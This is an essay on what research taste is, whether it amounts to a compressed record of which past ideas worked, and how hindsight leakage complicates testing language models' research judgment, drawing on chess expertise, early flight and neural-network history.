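# Research taste as compressed knowledge of which past ideas worked

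## What research taste means and how models know past outcomes

Research taste is the judgment researchers use to choose problems, methods and experiments before anyone knows how they will turn out, and to interpret the results. The phrase is common in machine learning, the field concerned with building programs that learn from examples. Chris Olah, known for his work on the inner workings of neural networks, notes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that researchers in the field have many more ideas than time to test them, and that one proper test often takes months. They therefore have to guess which ideas are worth testing, and people with good taste tend to guess right.

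Researchers have recently begun to apply the phrase "research taste" to machines. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, learn by predicting text, and they now write code and run experiments inside AI companies. To choose what to research, they would also need taste. Their taste is hard to test because their training text includes a great deal about how past research turned out.

### What people mean by the word

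Olah defines taste narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. Neel Nanda, who studies the same subject, uses the word much more broadly, for the intuitions and judgment behind every open-ended decision in a project, from choosing the problem to deciding whether an odd-looking plot is worth another day of work. If a supervisor hands a doctoral student a problem and the student runs exactly the handful of experiments that settle it, the student has shown plenty of taste by Nanda's definition but has had no occasion to show it by Olah's.

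Most other definitions fall between these. The *Research Taste* tag page on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the discussion forum LessWrong, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry", which is compatible with both views. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes it as judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their outcomes are known. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds the choice of what to read. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) lists the abilities to pick interesting problems, design experiments, and interpret the results.

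Jaffe and Sherburn give the model a fixed problem, so they measure only the second and third abilities they list. They acknowledge that this leaves out choosing problems. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) cites both Olah and Nanda and adopts wording close to Nanda's, but it aims to test only "experimental selection skills". A reader who knows the term "research taste" from Olah could take a good score on either test as evidence of an ability that neither test measures.

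Two narrower terms avoid this confusion. *Experiment selection* is choosing the next experiment or method when the problem and the measure of success are given. *Direction-setting* is choosing which problems to work on and when to drop them. A team debating which design to try next to raise a translation system's score on a standard test is doing experiment selection. The person who decided that the team should spend two years on translation was setting a direction. Interpreting results helps with both, since a team might respond to a disappointing score by trying a different experiment or by ending the project.

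The two activities differ in how soon a mistake becomes apparent (days in one case, often years in the other) and in whether there is an agreed score to reveal it. Companies also seem to treat them differently. Kanke cites a risk assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, of agents (language models that act on their own through software tools) inside four leading AI laboratories. METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The two activities are not sharply separate, though, because a choice that looks like a mere change of method can redirect a whole field, as in the example below.

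### How a language model acquires a record of outcomes

A *record of outcomes* is everything a person or model has learned about which past ideas worked and which failed. A researcher builds this record from experiments, papers and conversations, including many conversations about failures that nobody wrote up, while a language model builds it from text.

Developers collect an enormous body of text, the *training text*, and split it into short fragments. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the fragment that actually comes next, its loss is −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit for a probability of one half and about ten bits for one in a thousand. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce this loss. When method A beats method B in many passages, the loss is lower if those numbers make "A"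 the more likely continuation, so training stores the outcome of the comparison in them.

Scientific text repeats outcomes many times. A paper reports its result in a table and again in its abstract, and later papers restate it when they survey earlier work. Citation counts give a further sign of how the work fared. Some results also reach teaching material. The university slides *Attention & Transformers* include a short history of machine translation, with a table of scores from a 2014 English-to-French test. The scores are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a program's translation overlaps with a human one. An older phrase-based system scored 33.3, an early neural network about 17, and a combination of five larger networks 34.8. A model can learn from this table how the three approaches compared without having read the original papers. What it learns this way is biased towards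 success, because researchers publish what worked far more often than what did not.

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date at which its training text ends. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes models with cutoffs at various points in the past. It measures their surprise at short descriptions of historical events, each given with its year. Surprise is the number of bits described above, averaged over the length of the description. For the historical models, surprise starts to rise for events around the cutoff and stays higher for later ones. For an ordinary modern model, which has read about all of the events, surprise stays flat or even falls slightly towards recent times.

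A commercial model's training cutoff is less exact than the company's documentation suggests. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that companies publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, not to give testers a guarantee. The cutoff may cover only the main body of training text, and examples gathered later for fine-tuning may add a little newer information. Paleka and colleagues asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023, and it answered that it had no information about a meeting. When they then told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They do not claim this as proof, because newspapers were already discussing the visit in October and the model could have guessed. They argue that only the model's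 release date sets a firm limit on how recent its training data can be.

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measured this more systematically, using 849 popular machine-learning papers from May 2023 to August 2026. Claude Opus 5 was given only each paper's title, without any subtitle after the colon, and had to state the paper's problem, method and findings. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 against a summary of the real paper. The average was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 and 52.6 for papers from December. So the model could recount most prominent papers up to November 2025 from the title alone, but largely could not do so for those from December. Some of the December score may come from memory of papers that just made it into the training text, and some surely comes from guessing, since a title gives away a fair amount.

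*Contamination* occurs when test answers, or clues to them, appear in a model's training text. To deal with it, Wen and colleagues discarded every paper on which any of their models scored 80 or more. Jaffe and Sherburn were stricter with their own tasks. They required that no solution exist online and that copying a solution to a similar problem not earn a high score.

### A choice in early 2017

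A machine translation researcher in early 2017 might have had the time and computers for only one large project. The best systems then were recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence word by word, with each step needing the result of the one before. Most good systems also used attention, a component that lets the network look back over the whole source sentence as it produces each translated word and weigh which words matter. The researcher could improve recurrent networks further, or drop the recurrent part and build a model on attention alone.

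A well-read researcher could have made a good case for the second option. Each step of a recurrent network depends on the previous one, so the work on a sentence can't be spread over many processors at once, which limits how much text the network can train on in a given time. Attention was already part of the strongest systems. Rival translation systems used convolutions, which process neighbouring words together and in parallel, so recurrence was evidently not essential. But there was also a reasonable case against the second option. Recurrent networks had the best results, and attention had almost always been used alongside one, rarely in place of one. Attention by itself also doesn't account for word order, so the builder would have to add that information some other way, with no assurance that it would work well. A sensible researcher could have chosen either option on this evidence.

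*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., June 2017) introduced such a model, the Transformer. It scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English-to-German translation test, more than two points above the best earlier systems, and took significantly less time to train. Nearly every large language model since then descends from it.

The researcher in early 2017 could use only *foresight*, which means predicting the result of an idea without any information that depends on that result. *Hindsight* means knowing, directly or indirectly, how the idea being judged turned out, so knowing how other ideas turned out does not count. The researcher had a long record of other ideas, including recurrent networks that had worked and tricks that had failed, but did not know the outcome of this one. Any general-purpose language model today has both the record and the outcome. If someone gives it the 2017 choice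 and it picks attention, we can't tell from the answer alone which of them it used.

A model can learn how past ideas turned out in two ways. *Direct recall* is remembering the published result of the idea being judged, such as the Transformer's score of 28.4 or the sentence in the abstract that declares the new design superior. *Indirect leakage* comes from other text that depends on the result without stating it. If a developer deleted the Transformer paper from the training text, along with every passage that quotes its scores, the model would still read in *Investigating the originality of scientific papers across time and domain* (2025) that "an explosion of research" into similar models followed, and that the widely used language model BERT was an early front-runner among them. *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages* (2024) presents attention without recurrence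 as the natural next step in the field's history, and thousands of later papers take the architecture for granted.

Indirect leakage is also hard to catch because a model's explanation may not reveal where its preference came from. A present-day model can say it prefers attention because recurrent networks process words one at a time and therefore train slowly. That is true, and a good researcher would have said the same in 2017. The explanation looks the same whether the preference came from that argument or from nine years of papers showing that attention worked. A title test like the one Wen and colleagues ran would not help, because it detects only direct recall.

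An obvious way to stop a model from using its knowledge of later events is to tell it to forget them. The prompts in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) do this. One tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a given year and forbids it to reason about anything later, even if it seems familiar. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares this simulated ignorance with real ignorance and finds it a poor substitute. A model may avoid mentioning later events while the accuracy of its forecasts still reflects them, so the comparison measures how accurate the forecasts are and ignores whether the reasoning seems free of later knowledge. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reaches the strict but reasonable conclusion that even a correct prediction counts as a failure if it relies on information from after the date in question.

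Search tools can also introduce hindsight. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although hardly anyone outside the field cared about it then. The pages were old, but a newer search engine had ranked them. Revised documents introduce hindsight more directly. The text of *Attention Is All You Need* now online is the seventh version, from August 2023, but it is listed under the first submission date of June 2017.

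The question itself can reveal the answer, a problem Paleka and colleagues call logical leakage. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 is given a question from 2021 that asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. If the forecaster knows that the examiner already has the answer, it must be "no", because she would have turned 100 only in 2026. Tests that draw their ideas from published papers have a similar problem, because publication is some evidence that an idea worked.

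The remaining option is a *date split*, a test that uses only ideas whose results appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model cannot have read about them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a model may recall outcomes from before the cutoff but has to reason about later ones. A date split leaves few ideas to test, all of them recent, and today's general-purpose models can never be tested this way on the choice of 2017.

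One could instead train a model on data with an earlier cutoff. *SciTBERT* (2026) is a family of models for scientific text, one for each year, each trained only on papers and patents that existed by the end of its year. The rules for splitting text into fragments also come from that period. A version with a cutoff at the end of 2016 would have about as little information about the Transformer's success as the imaginary researcher, although it would itself be a Transformer. Models of this type fill in missing words and do not hold conversations, so one could not ask it for an opinion in the ordinary way.

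### Three views

On one view, research taste is mostly a condensed record of which past ideas worked. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) starts from this view, reasoning that researchers form useful intuitions from patterns across earlier work and that a model might learn to do the same.

Others hold that good judgment goes beyond the record of past outcomes, and that the most important choices often go against that record. Christian Szegedy, quoted by Olah, recalls that most of his mistakes came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work was what "everybody called initially useless".

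The remaining view is that, whatever taste may be in people, a model shows only hindsight when it picks the winner among ideas whose outcomes it has read about. Showing more than that would take a test on outcomes it could not know.

The first and last of these views are compatible, and a fair number of people probably hold both. Where the views disagree, the disagreements could in principle be tested. If taste is condensed experience, experienced researchers' guesses should get worse as ideas become less like what they have seen, whereas some of those guesses should stay good if taste is something more. Another test is whether a model trained on past results keeps its advantage on ideas from after its training cutoff. Even if it does so when selecting experiments, where feedback is quick and the goal is fixed, the advantage may not carry over to setting research directions, where there are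 few past examples to learn from and outcomes may take years to arrive.

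## The view that taste is learned from past outcomes

Some people think research taste is mostly a condensed record of past outcomes, though researchers often praise it as if it were a gift. On this view, a person acquires taste by watching many ideas succeed or fail, which is slow because any one researcher sees so few. Neel Nanda explains it through his own field: "Think of training your intuition like training a network". A new network starts with more or less arbitrary internal numbers and gives bad answers until it has seen plenty of examples. Nanda thinks a new researcher's hunches are bad for the same reason.

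Nanda thinks the gut feeling that an idea is promising, which is what most people mean by "taste", comes from examples. He also says that talent matters, and he counts explicit knowledge of the subject, a sense of what the field needs and stubborn conviction as parts of taste. He warns that taste carries over poorly from one field to another, as one would expect if it were a record of outcomes in a particular field.

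### Why it takes so long

In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah argues that taste is hard to learn because tests are so slow that a researcher finds out only a few times a year whether an idea was any good. A single experiment gives feedback much sooner than a whole project, so Nanda expects people to become good at choosing experiments well before they become good at direction-setting, and tells beginners not to worry about direction-setting.

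Olah and Nanda both recommend ways to learn that take less time than testing every idea oneself. Olah suggests writing down a list of ideas, asking a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and talking over the disagreements. He also suggests watching what happens when somebody else tries an idea one has already had. A researcher with tens or hundreds of untested ideas will see other people test some of them. Nanda suggests guessing the mentor's answer before asking a question, and guessing a paper's results before reading them.

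L Rudolf L, who interviewed several researchers about what makes them good at their work, argues that the quick way to develop taste is to see a lot of evidence about research ideas failing or succeeding. He estimates that a big machine-learning experiment might take a month, while a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour, so feedback from a mentor comes about 7,000 times faster.

That figure leaves out how often the mentor is wrong. Suppose the mentor's verdict matches the eventual result seven times in ten, and that good and bad ideas are equally common. The real result would then give one bit of information, and the mentor's verdict about 0.12 bits. The advantage shrinks to roughly 800 times, which is still very large. But the calculation assumes that the mentor's mistakes are independent, and they probably aren't. If a mentor wrongly dislikes a whole family of methods, a student who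 asks for verdicts on a hundred of them mostly learns the dislike. Olah similarly advises researchers to examine the taste of the group around them, since their own taste probably came from there.

L Rudolf L also explains why a slight edge in judgment can look like magic to others. If a proof needs four correct steps in a row, somebody who picks the right step 80% of the time completes it on 41% of attempts, compared with 13% for somebody who picks the right step 60% of the time. Similarly, if two people are looking for the correct explanation of a result, and one has 10 bits of uncertainty left and the other 15, the second is searching a space 32 times as large. If experience keeps a senior researcher a few bits ahead, their guesses will seem uncanny to a student, even though the only difference between the two is the evidence the senior researcher has already absorbed.

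### Chess masters and recognition

Psychologists had a version of this idea long before it was useful in machine learning. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner a position from the middle of a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master put back about 16 pieces, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner. So the master had a better memory for the sort of arrangements that chess games produce, not a better memory in general.

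Chase and Simon also timed the players as they rebuilt the boards. Pieces that a player set down within about two seconds of each other tended to be related, for example because one defended the other or because they were the same colour and stood side by side. A longer pause tended to mark the start of a new group. Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered a handful of familiar groups, while the beginner had to remember single pieces. Elsewhere, they estimated that a master has stored around 50,000 patterns, which they compared to the vocabulary of a good reader. They also knew of nobody who had become a grandmaster with less than about ten years of intense devotion to the game.

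Three players is a small sample. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled later experiments and found that stronger players do have a small advantage on random boards. Their large advantage on real positions has held up.

A player who remembers a position still needs to know what to do in it. Simon proposed that each stored pattern comes with information about what usually follows or works, so seeing the pattern brings the move to mind. In 1992 he wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Experts are aware of the result of recognition but not the process, which is why the result feels like a hunch.

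The outcome view of research taste in effect applies Simon's account to research, where it fits only partly. A chess player gets thousands of games, each with an undisputed result within hours, under rules that stay the same for centuries. A researcher gets a few results a year, argues with colleagues about what they mean, and works in a field that keeps changing.

### What compression means here

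Suppose a researcher has tried 40 ways of improving a language model. Twenty changed the design of the network, and 4 of those worked. The other 20 changed the training text, and 15 of those worked. She could try to remember all 40 attempts, or just keep an estimated success rate for each kind of change.

The estimates start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the average of the possible rates, weighted by how probable each has become, equals (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That gives 5/22, or 0.23, for design changes and 16/22, or 0.73, for text changes. These two numbers replace the forty episodes, and she can use them to estimate a new idea's chance of success, provided she can tell whether it is a design change or a text change.

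Taste learned from past outcomes is compression in the literal sense. If a researcher has tried two kinds of idea twenty times each, recording every result as a success or a failure takes 40 bits, while recording the number of successes for each kind takes fewer than nine. She loses the order of the results and the reasons for them. To keep learning, she also needs to record the number of attempts, because ten new results should move an estimate based on five attempts much more than one based on twenty.

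A real researcher would need thousands of such estimates, for kinds of idea that overlap, and probably couldn't list them. The example also depends on "design change" and "text change" being the right groups. She could have sorted the same forty attempts by how much computing each one used, or by who suggested it, and gotten different rates and different advice. Someone who holds the outcome view can answer that experience also teaches the grouping, since some ways of sorting ideas predict later results better than others. That seems right to me, but learning the grouping takes far more than forty attempts, and some of the sorting presumably comes from Nanda's explicit knowledge of the subject.

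The formula also shows how a short record can mislead. In *Two rules for good research taste*, a machine-learning researcher describes choosing a doctoral subject when only one program of a certain type had succeeded. That program, PILCO, learned to control a machine by first building a model of how the machine behaves, and it worked because it kept track of the uncertainty in that model. Tracking uncertainty is the speciality of Bayesian machine learning, so the researcher chose that field. One success in one attempt gives an estimate of 2/3, but a single case is weak evidence. PILCO turned out to be more or less a one-off, and after spending years mastering the field, the researcher concluded that its methods would never work as hoped.

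The essay calls taste something "forged by repeated contact with reality". Its advice, which resembles the estimates above put into words, is to distrust directions that need a lot of mathematics and offer promise instead of results, and to build on technology that already works. The writer reports feeling these judgments in the body, sometimes as a faster heartbeat and sometimes as disgust, and says that nobody can really pass taste on to someone who lacks the experience. The description fits Simon's account. But it is one person's story, and someone else might have learned a different lesson from the same years.

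### How taste goes out of date

Suppose our researcher now tries ten more changes to the training text, and only two work, perhaps because she and her colleagues have already made the easy improvements. If she counts all thirty attempts equally, she has 17 successes in 30 and an estimate of 18/32, or 0.56. If she counts each older attempt as half an attempt, she has 9.5 successes in 20 and an estimate of 10.5/22, or 0.48. If she counts only the ten new attempts, her estimate is 3/12, or 0.25, which is hardly better than the 0.23 for design changes.

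Each of these numbers is a reasonable summary of something, but they lead to different decisions. She would keep working on the text if she used 0.56 or 0.48, but would have no particular reason to if she used 0.25. If she had compressed her record so much that she no longer knew which attempts were recent, she could not consider which number to use.

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about how AI could change research, has the most developed account of this view. He treats taste as a kind of capital that a person or team builds up by observing experiments, directly or through books and conversations. They lose it as people forget, get distracted and grow old, and as the frontier of research moves and intuitions that used to be good stop applying. The loss is slow in a steady field, but he thinks it can be very fast in AI.

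Suppose a result loses half its value every year, and a researcher sees 20 results a year. This year's results are worth 20, last year's 10, the year before's 5, and so on. The total never exceeds 40, however long her career. After about four years she has nearly all the taste she will ever have, and from then on new results do little more than replace the value that old ones lose. If results keep their value longer, the ceiling is higher and her taste keeps improving for longer. So the outcome view does not imply that the oldest researcher has the best taste. How much age helps depends on how fast the field moves, and evidence from human careers and forecasts can test that.

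A researcher can raise the ceiling on her taste in only a few ways. She can see more results, choose work where results stay relevant, or learn more from each result, which Sourbut calls sample efficiency. He thinks sample efficiency is where people and teams really differ, and that it is hard to improve. He says doubling a team's taste is very difficult, and that hiring more people doesn't do it.

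### What a model could learn from more outcomes

A model could eventually develop much better research taste than a person, because it can read more reports of experiments than anyone could in a lifetime, and copies of it can share what each has observed. Sourbut points out that today's models can already discuss experimental design sensibly, if sometimes in a basic way, because the text they learned from contains many hints about what good experiments look like.

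Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, describes a more deliberate method. In reply to an argument that AI research taste might improve itself at an accelerating rate, he wrote that giving an AI very good taste might be somewhat tricky, but not that hard if developers trained it to predict experimental results. They would show the model a description of an experiment, ask it for the result, and correct it after running the experiment. Then they would use its predictions to decide what to run next.

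If the model is 98% sure how an experiment will come out, running it yields only about 0.14 bits of information on average, so there is little reason to run it. If the model thinks either of two results is equally likely, the experiment yields a full bit, though the question may still be trivial. Greenblatt is optimistic because a model can be trained on the results of tens of thousands of experiments, which provide fairly clean feedback, while a person can't. At Olah's rate of a few results a year, a person would need a couple of thousand years to get ten thousand results of their own. Greenblatt did not claim to know how much all this would speed up research. Researchers have begun to measure whether models trained on past results can predict which new ideas will succeed.

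The argument he was replying to raises a problem for the outcome view. It includes a rough guess that the very best researchers may have about ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, despite having nearly the same brains and amount of experience. If taste is a record of outcomes, people with similar records should have similar taste. Sourbut's sample efficiency could explain the difference, since two people can learn very different amounts from the same experiments. But the more of the difference is attributed to how well people learn, the less it helps to cite how much a model has read.

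### The failures that nobody publishes

The main objection to having a model learn taste from past outcomes is that what it reads is biased towards success. Nanda and L Rudolf L both recommend reading papers but warn that papers have this bias. A researcher in a laboratory also sees the failures, often several for every success, and estimating which ideas will work requires both.

The damage done by missing failures depends on which ones are missing. Suppose that, in the example of the forty attempts, researchers publish every success but only one failure in ten. Design changes will then appear to work 71% of the time, although the true rate is 20%, and text changes will appear to work 97% of the time, although the true rate is 75%. Text changes still come out ahead, and a reader who knew that only one failure in ten was published could calculate the true rates. A model that learned only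 from this record would be overconfident about both kinds of change but would still choose correctly between them.

The published record can rank kinds of idea wrongly when the filter differs between them. If researchers publish all their failed text changes but only one in twenty of their failed design changes, the record shows design changes working 83% of the time and text changes 75%, even though text changes actually work more often. Reading more papers won't fix this. I don't know of any good estimate of how uneven the real filter is, but it is probably uneven, since some failures are more embarrassing or commercially sensitive than others.

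Some of the published successes may not be successes either. In *leogao's shortform*, a set of short notes on doing machine-learning research, leogao claims that most papers don't replicate, that "most techniques that sound intuitively plausible don't work", and that most techniques look good only because the comparison was weak. These are one person's impressions, not backed by counts. If they are even half right, a model that treats published results as true has learned many wrong outcomes. A researcher who tries a published method and finds that it does nothing corrects her own view of it, but usually tells only her close colleagues.

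Later writing also gives some evidence of which ideas worked, because papers nobody builds on tend to be forgotten. But a method can be forgotten because it failed, was hard to use, or came out the same week as something more exciting, and it is hard to tell these cases apart using the published record.

The reply to the objection is that laboratories do record their failures internally. Machine-learning teams log the settings and scores of their experiments, including the unsuccessful ones. Sourbut suggests that developers could train a model on these logs and on interviews with experienced researchers, which would give it some of the record that papers leave out. An AI company would not need anyone's permission to use its own logs.

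I find this reply convincing about the missing failures, but less so about what can be learned from a log. A log shows that a run scored badly, but often not whether the idea was bad or the code had a bug. leogao thinks a surprising result in one's own experiment is 80% likely to be a bug until proven otherwise, and also says that a good idea can take many tries before it works. If an idea fails nine times and works on the tenth, a model that counts runs will estimate its success rate at 2/12, or 0.17, and rate it as a bad idea. The researchers who kept going until the tenth try knew something that made the first nine failures look like bad luck, and they may never have recorded it in the log.

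Sourbut expects a model to gain only a limited amount from absorbing a laboratory's old logs all at once, though he doesn't know how limited. People usually learn more by doing research than by reading or hearing about it, which he attributes to how little of the experience gets into words. The model would also lack everything the laboratory's staff collectively know but have never written down, and old logs lose value like any other record. He sees an alternative in letting models learn by running experiments themselves under expert supervision. He compares this to taking on junior researchers, which costs something at the start and requires the employer to put up with their mistakes.

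## The view that judgment goes beyond the record of outcomes

A record of past outcomes is least useful for an idea unlike anything anyone has tried, and such ideas have sometimes been the most important. People who think research taste is more than condensed experience usually have these cases in mind. Some explain them by an understanding of causes, others by a sense of beauty, and others simply point to researchers who persisted for decades despite discouraging evidence and were right.

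### Knowing why something should work

In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) respond to colleagues who expect AI to take over most decisions. They argue that a language model works backwards from data, whereas a person can form a theory of what causes what and test it by intervening in the world. On most accounts of rationality, the strength of a belief should match the evidence for it. But Felin and Holweg argue that new knowledge often begins with *data-belief asymmetry*, a belief that goes beyond the evidence or even against it, because someone has to hold the belief before anyone will run the experiments that could support it.

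Their main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and concluded that human flight was impossible. Lord Kelvin, one of the great physicists of the time, declined to join an aeronautical society because he had no faith in the project. Otto Lilienthal died in 1896 while trying to fly, and Samuel Langley failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. Under the previous section's formula for success rates, a record of a hundred failures and no successes would have given the next machine a 1/102 chance, or about 1%.

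The Wright brothers asked why the earlier machines had failed. They split the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and worked on each. LeConte had studied the weight of birds, while the brothers studied how birds hold their wings in a turn. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel and tested wings of different shapes and sizes at different angles.

Lift grows roughly in proportion to wing area and to the square of airspeed. If a model wing lifts one pound in the tunnel, a wing of the same shape with 200 times the area should lift about 200 pounds at the same speed, and about 800 at twice the speed. An engineer can work this out before anyone has flown a machine of that size. The same reasoning explains the limit LeConte saw on the size of flying birds. Doubling every dimension of a bird multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so it must fly about 1.4 times as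 fast to stay up. As birds get larger, their muscles soon can't supply enough power to do this, but an engine may be able to. LeConte had found a real pattern, but someone who knew its cause could see why it did not apply to machines.

The case in early 2017 for building a translator on attention alone was similar, since it was based on the reason recurrent networks trained slowly rather than on any earlier success.

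A defender of the outcome view can reply that the theory came from the record of earlier work. The Wright brothers asked the Smithsonian Institution for details of earlier flight attempts, and they studied Lilienthal's records and the machines of several other pioneers. Their tunnel tests then showed that some of Lilienthal's lift figures were too high. So they had a much more detailed record than Kelvin did. A sceptic could note only whether each earlier machine flew, while the brothers kept the wing shapes, the weather and the way each machine failed. On the outcome view, a theory is a detailed record that has been compressed well. This is largely right. The rule about area and speed summarizes thousands of measurements, much as two success rates summarized forty attempts.

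But much of what the Wrights compressed was observation and measurement, such as how a bird's wing moves in a turn or how much lift a wing produces at a given angle, rather than a record of which ideas had worked. If "record of outcomes" covered every observation a person has ever made, the outcome view would claim only that people learn from experience, which hardly anybody denies. The narrower and more interesting version of the view leaves out part of what the Wrights knew.

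Felin and Holweg also draw a conclusion about machines, but their argument for it is weaker. They imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything published up to then. They argue that it would describe Galileo as deluded for claiming that the Earth goes round the Sun, because texts supporting an Earth-centred universe vastly outnumbered the rest. They add that it couldn't distinguish his apparent delusion from the real one of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who believed in astrology.

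The example assumes that a model answers by counting mentions. Predicting text well may sometimes require following an argument, and the texts of 1633 included Galileo's reports of what he saw through his telescope. An experiment could test whether a model would give those reports their proper weight. Felin and Holweg wrote about the models of 2024 and acknowledge that later systems might reproduce the reasoning they describe. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), a reply to them and to others, warns that merely pointing to the difference between human and machine thinking can lead people to underestimate the machines.

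They admit that it is difficult to tell beforehand whether a belief is deluded or merely ahead of its time, and that they "opportunistically selected" an example in which the unlikely belief proved correct. Lilienthal and Langley also believed in flight, but neither achieved piloted, powered flight.

### Elegance and what is worth knowing

Others think the extra ingredient is closer to an artist's taste. W. I. B. Beveridge, a professor of animal pathology at Cambridge, described scientific taste in *The Art of Scientific Investigation* (1957) as "a sense of beauty or aesthetic sensibility". Someone who has it feels that a line of work is interesting for its own sake and worth following, perhaps without knowing why. He compared it to writing, where people usually feel that a sentence is right without analysing its grammar. He thought researchers use it to choose subjects, to drop hypotheses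 that need too many repairs and to judge discoveries before the evidence is decisive. He wanted them to rely on reasoning when they had enough evidence to do so.

Ilya Sutskever is a co-author of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current era of AI. Asked about research taste by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said he is guided by an aesthetic of how AI should be, which he gets from thinking correctly about how people are. For example, he thinks the brain's folds probably don't matter but its neurons probably do, because there are so many of them, so a designer should copy the neurons. He looks for "beauty, simplicity, elegance, correct inspiration from the brain", and the more of these an idea has, the more confident he is in what he calls a top-down belief.

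Sutskever says that because a failed experiment may only reflect a bug, researchers use this top-down belief to decide whether to keep debugging. This can be reasonable. Suppose a good idea still fails on 70% of attempts, because of bugs and bad settings, and a bad idea always fails. After nine failures, a researcher who began with even odds should put the chance that the idea is good at about 4%. One who began 90% sure should still put it at about 27%, which could easily justify a tenth attempt. But this helps only if the initial confidence was deserved. A researcher who feels 90% sure of every beautiful idea, but is right about only half of them, will spend years on bad ideas.

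Beveridge's account also includes the value of a result, which a tally of successes leaves out. Suppose one project has a 90% chance of improving a familiar test score by a tenth of a point, and another has a 10% chance of showing that machines can learn without labelled examples. Someone who chooses by success rate will always take the first. This matters less in experiment selection, where somebody has already settled what counts as success, than in direction-setting, where judging value is most of the difficulty.

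Beveridge's account of where this sense of beauty comes from is fully compatible with the outcome view. He says a person's taste is the sum of what other people have taught them and of their own experience and thinking. He advises people to cultivate it by reading how discoveries came about, and he says that only results can show whether a person's feelings are reliable. The beauty he describes may simply be how it feels to have the kind of recognition that Simon found in chess players.

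Sutskever's examples can be read the same way. Artificial neurons and learning from experience had both succeeded long before he gave the interview, so he could have learned from decades of results which features of the brain to find beautiful. Real neurons also communicate in brief electrical spikes, which most successful artificial networks leave out. A researcher in 1990 could have appealed to the brain just as sincerely to insist on spikes. Sutskever doesn't say how anyone could know which inspiration is "correct" without trying the alternatives.

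Judgments of value are harder to reduce to outcomes, because calling a question fruitful already assumes some standard of what matters. Researchers do learn from history which questions proved fruitful, but no number of experimental results would supply that standard. People pick it up from teachers, colleagues and their own curiosity, and a language model can read what people have said they care about. The standard may well be learned, but from other people's judgments.

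### Neural networks before 2012

Supporters of this view often point to the small group who kept working on neural networks when most of their field had given up. The networks had already fallen from favour once. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 about an early type, the perceptron, and the whole approach was in disrepute when Geoffrey Hinton began his graduate work in 1972, according to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*. The approach recovered in the 1980s, after researchers popularised a practical way to train networks with several layers. Yann LeCun used one to read handwritten postcodes, and banks adopted such networks to check the amounts on cheques.

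Support for neural networks then collapsed again. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history based partly on interviews, reports that between 1995 and 2007 institutions rarely funded the work, conferences refused papers on it and its results remained limited. The group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio depended on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. One computer-vision researcher remembered that "nobody could get those machines to work", apart from about five laboratories.

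Most of the field had moved to support-vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by finding the boundary with the widest gap between them. They did very well on small datasets, and the error they reduce in training is *convex*, shaped like a single bowl, so always moving downhill leads to the lowest point. A neural network's error has many dips, and training could stop in a poor one. When NIPS, a leading conference, turned down the group's papers in 2007, the group held its own meeting in a Vancouver hotel, where LeCun gave a talk asking who was afraid of non-convex error functions.

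The scores differ from the opinions. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt compared methods on a standard set of handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The best support-vector machine in their table had an error rate of 0.6%, or 60 mistakes. A simple convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over an image, had an error rate of 0.4%, or 40 mistakes.

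The comparison was not quite even, because Simard and colleagues had trained the network on extra copies of the digits, warped to imitate a wobbling hand, while the support-vector machine had seen only simpler distortions such as shifts and slants. With those simpler distortions, the convolutional network also had an error rate of 0.6%. The digit results are therefore best read as a tie. They suggest that the network could make better use of extra data, and they gave no reason to abandon neural networks.

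Yet Simard and colleagues also report that the organisers of NIPS had noticed in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. The previous section considered unpublished failures, but here the selection of papers may have hidden some successes of an unfashionable method. A reader who knew only the conference's proceedings would have thought worse of neural networks than their digit scores justified.

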